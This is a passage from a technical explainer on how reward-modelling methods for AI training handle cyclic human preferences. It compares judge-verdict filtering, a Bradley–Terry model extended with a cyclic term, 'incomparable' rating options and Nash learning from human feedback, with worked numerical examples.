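This removed about 20% of the data. Yu and colleagues then measured the share of answers that belonged to a contradictory group when the small judge compared new ones. Averaged over five training sets, it was 64.3% after training on all the data and 50.5% after training on the filtered data. Deleting a random 20% made little difference. (These figures are much higher than the cycle rates in other studies because ties can complete a loop, and one loop can draw in many answers.)

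Agreement with people rose from 66.5% to 67.1%. The people had compared just two answers to each question, so their verdicts could not contain a cycle. The small gain is therefore not evidence that people's preferences are transitive.

If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A in both orders, each has one win, so the filter ranks them equally and deletes all six verdicts. The filter can also create a preference that the larger model doesn't have. Suppose the larger model always picks A+ over A but is undecided between B and either version, so its verdicts on those pairs change with the order. If a tie counts as a win for both sides, A+ and B have two wins and A has one. The filter then deletes both verdicts on A+ and B but keeps the verdict that favours B over A, so the small judge learns that B is better than A.

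Yu and colleagues attribute the contradictions to low-quality data, but in an appendix they describe three answers that form a cycle because one is the most rigorous, one the most vivid and one the richest in content. The filter treats such a cycle the same as one caused by careless judging.

### Keeping cycles in the model

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, add a cyclic part to the Bradley–Terry model. In its simplest form, each answer has both a score and a position on a circle, and

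P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b + k sin θ))

where θ is the angle from A to B and k is the strength of the cyclic part. Place three stories a third of a turn apart, with equal scores. The sine of 120 degrees is 0.87, so if k is 0.8 the cyclic part adds 0.69 for A over B, for B over C and for C over A. That makes each probability two-thirds, exactly as in the data.

The score still matters for a story that is better than all three. Since the cyclic part cannot add or subtract more than k, a story whose score is more than k above the others will beat them wherever it sits on the circle. Huang and colleagues prove that a purely cyclic model of fixed size cannot guarantee this for every cycle. In their test on artificial data, with three answers in a cycle and a fourth that beat them all, the combined model found the best answer sooner than a purely cyclic one and ended up more accurate.

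The advantage is smaller on realistic data. RewardBench 2 tests whether a model can tell good answers from bad ones. With the small Gemma-2B, the combined model scored 57.6%, against 55.9% for Bradley–Terry and 56.4% for the best purely cyclic model. With Llama-3.1-8B, it scored 71.0%, and the other two each scored 70.1%. The benchmark does not test for circular preferences, so the improvement may come from the combined model's greater flexibility rather than its ability to represent them.

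The two parts also didn't separate cleanly. The cyclic part contains no ordinary ranking only if the answers' positions average out to the centre of the circle, and in one trained model they were well off centre. A developer therefore can't use the size of the cyclic part to measure how circular people's preferences are. The model also doesn't distinguish a cycle of tastes from one caused by a labelling error, because it is trained to reproduce whatever the data contain.

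Some cycles may never arise if raters can decline to choose. In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) let raters answer that the first option is better, the second is better, the two are equal, or the two are incomparable. Their model gives each option one score per criterion. A clear preference becomes more likely as the total difference in scores grows, and "incomparable" becomes more likely as the criteria conflict more.

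With two criteria and one possible setting of the model, the chance of "first is better" is 84% if the first story is 3 points ahead on both. If it is 3 points ahead on one and 3 behind on the other, the chance of "incomparable" is 94%. If the stories have the same scores, "equal" is the most likely answer, at 48%. A Bradley–Terry model that added up the scores would give the first story a 50% chance of being preferred in both of the last two cases. But the developer has to know the number of criteria, and Drago and colleagues prove that for any model of this kind, the search for the best fit may settle on a poor solution. They also set aside raters who answer "incomparable" because the question is unclear, so a developer would have to detect those answers by other means.

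### Choosing what no rival beats

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, do without scores. They train a preference model that takes two answers and estimates the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. They then look for a policy, meaning a set of probabilities for giving each answer, that no rival policy beats more than half the time:

choose π to maximise the minimum over π′ of P(π beats π′)

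Such a policy is a Nash equilibrium of a game between two models that each try to give the preferred answer. This is the same idea as the maximal lottery. For the three stories, the policy offers each one a third of the time. Any story then wins half its comparisons with the policy on average, since (1/2 + 2/3 + 1/3)/3 = 1/2.

The difference from training on scores is clearest when the cycle is slightly uneven. In an example adapted from Munos and colleagues, 30% of people prefer story A to B, 35% prefer B to C and 35% prefer C to A, and each person chooses at random in the other two pairs. Nobody's preferences are circular, but the group prefers A to B 65% of the time, B to C 67.5% and C to A 67.5%. B gets the highest score because it wins slightly more often overall. A model trained only to maximise the score would therefore always offer B, even though people usually prefer A to B. If the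 first group grew to just over a third, with the other two still equal, the model would switch entirely to A. The Nash policy offers A and B 35% of the time each and C 30%, and it changes only gradually as the groups change.

In practice, the model being trained competes against a mixture of its current and original versions, and training makes winning answers more likely. Munos and colleagues tried this on models that write summaries, with another AI model as the judge. Their best version beat every other model they tested and won 59.8% of its comparisons with a model trained on scores. They caution that the two approaches used different underlying models, so the result does not show which is better. Their results also contain a cycle: the score-trained model won 51.1% of its comparisons with one Nash version, that version won 51.2% against a second, and the second won 51.0% against the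 score-trained model. These margins are so small that the cycle could easily be due to chance.

Later work has mostly improved the search for the equilibrium. Training usually penalizes moving far from the original model, and this penalty shifts the equilibrium. *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) proves that one method reaches the unshifted equilibrium without the penalty, as long as some equilibrium gives every answer a nonzero probability. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that simple versions of the training can do very badly when the penalty is weak, because they explore too little, and adds deliberate exploration. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) applies the approach to image generators.

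A Nash policy does not always protect minority tastes. Liu and colleagues prove that, leaving ties aside, it offers a variety of answers only if no single answer beats all the others by majority. They also prove that such a winner becomes rare as the number of answers grows. But this second result assumes a limit on how much more common one ranking can be than another. Ten answers have 3.6 million possible rankings, and as the number of answers grows, no ranking can keep a noticeable share of the raters. The assumption therefore rules out a widely shared taste. If 60% of people prefer photographs and 40% prefer drawings, there is no cycle, and the Nash policy always offers the majority's favourite photograph.

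The policy is also only as good as the preference model. Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026) point out in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* that training can favour exactly those answers that an imperfect preference model overrates. For example, if the model wrongly ranks the populations of three cities in a cycle, training on it teaches the Nash policy to give a wrong answer some of the time. With a correct preference model, the policy would always give the right answer.

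| Method | What happens to the cycle A, B, C | What the method assumes about cycles |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | Equal scores, so every prediction is one-half | They are noise around one scale |
| Yu and colleagues' filter | Deletes the verdicts | They are errors |
| Huang and colleagues' model | Reproduces the two-thirds preferences | They are part of people's preferences |
| Nash learning | Offers each story a third of the time | They are real, and a lottery is a fair response |

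The six-part test can show where a cycle came from, which none of these methods can do. If a cycle disappears when the tester swaps the order of the stories, averaging over both orders is enough, and a cyclic model would only preserve the bias. If the cycle comes from a panel whose members each have a stable ranking, deleting the verdicts discards evidence of real tastes. A lottery is then one option, though a magazine that knows each reader's camp could instead send each reader the story they prefer.
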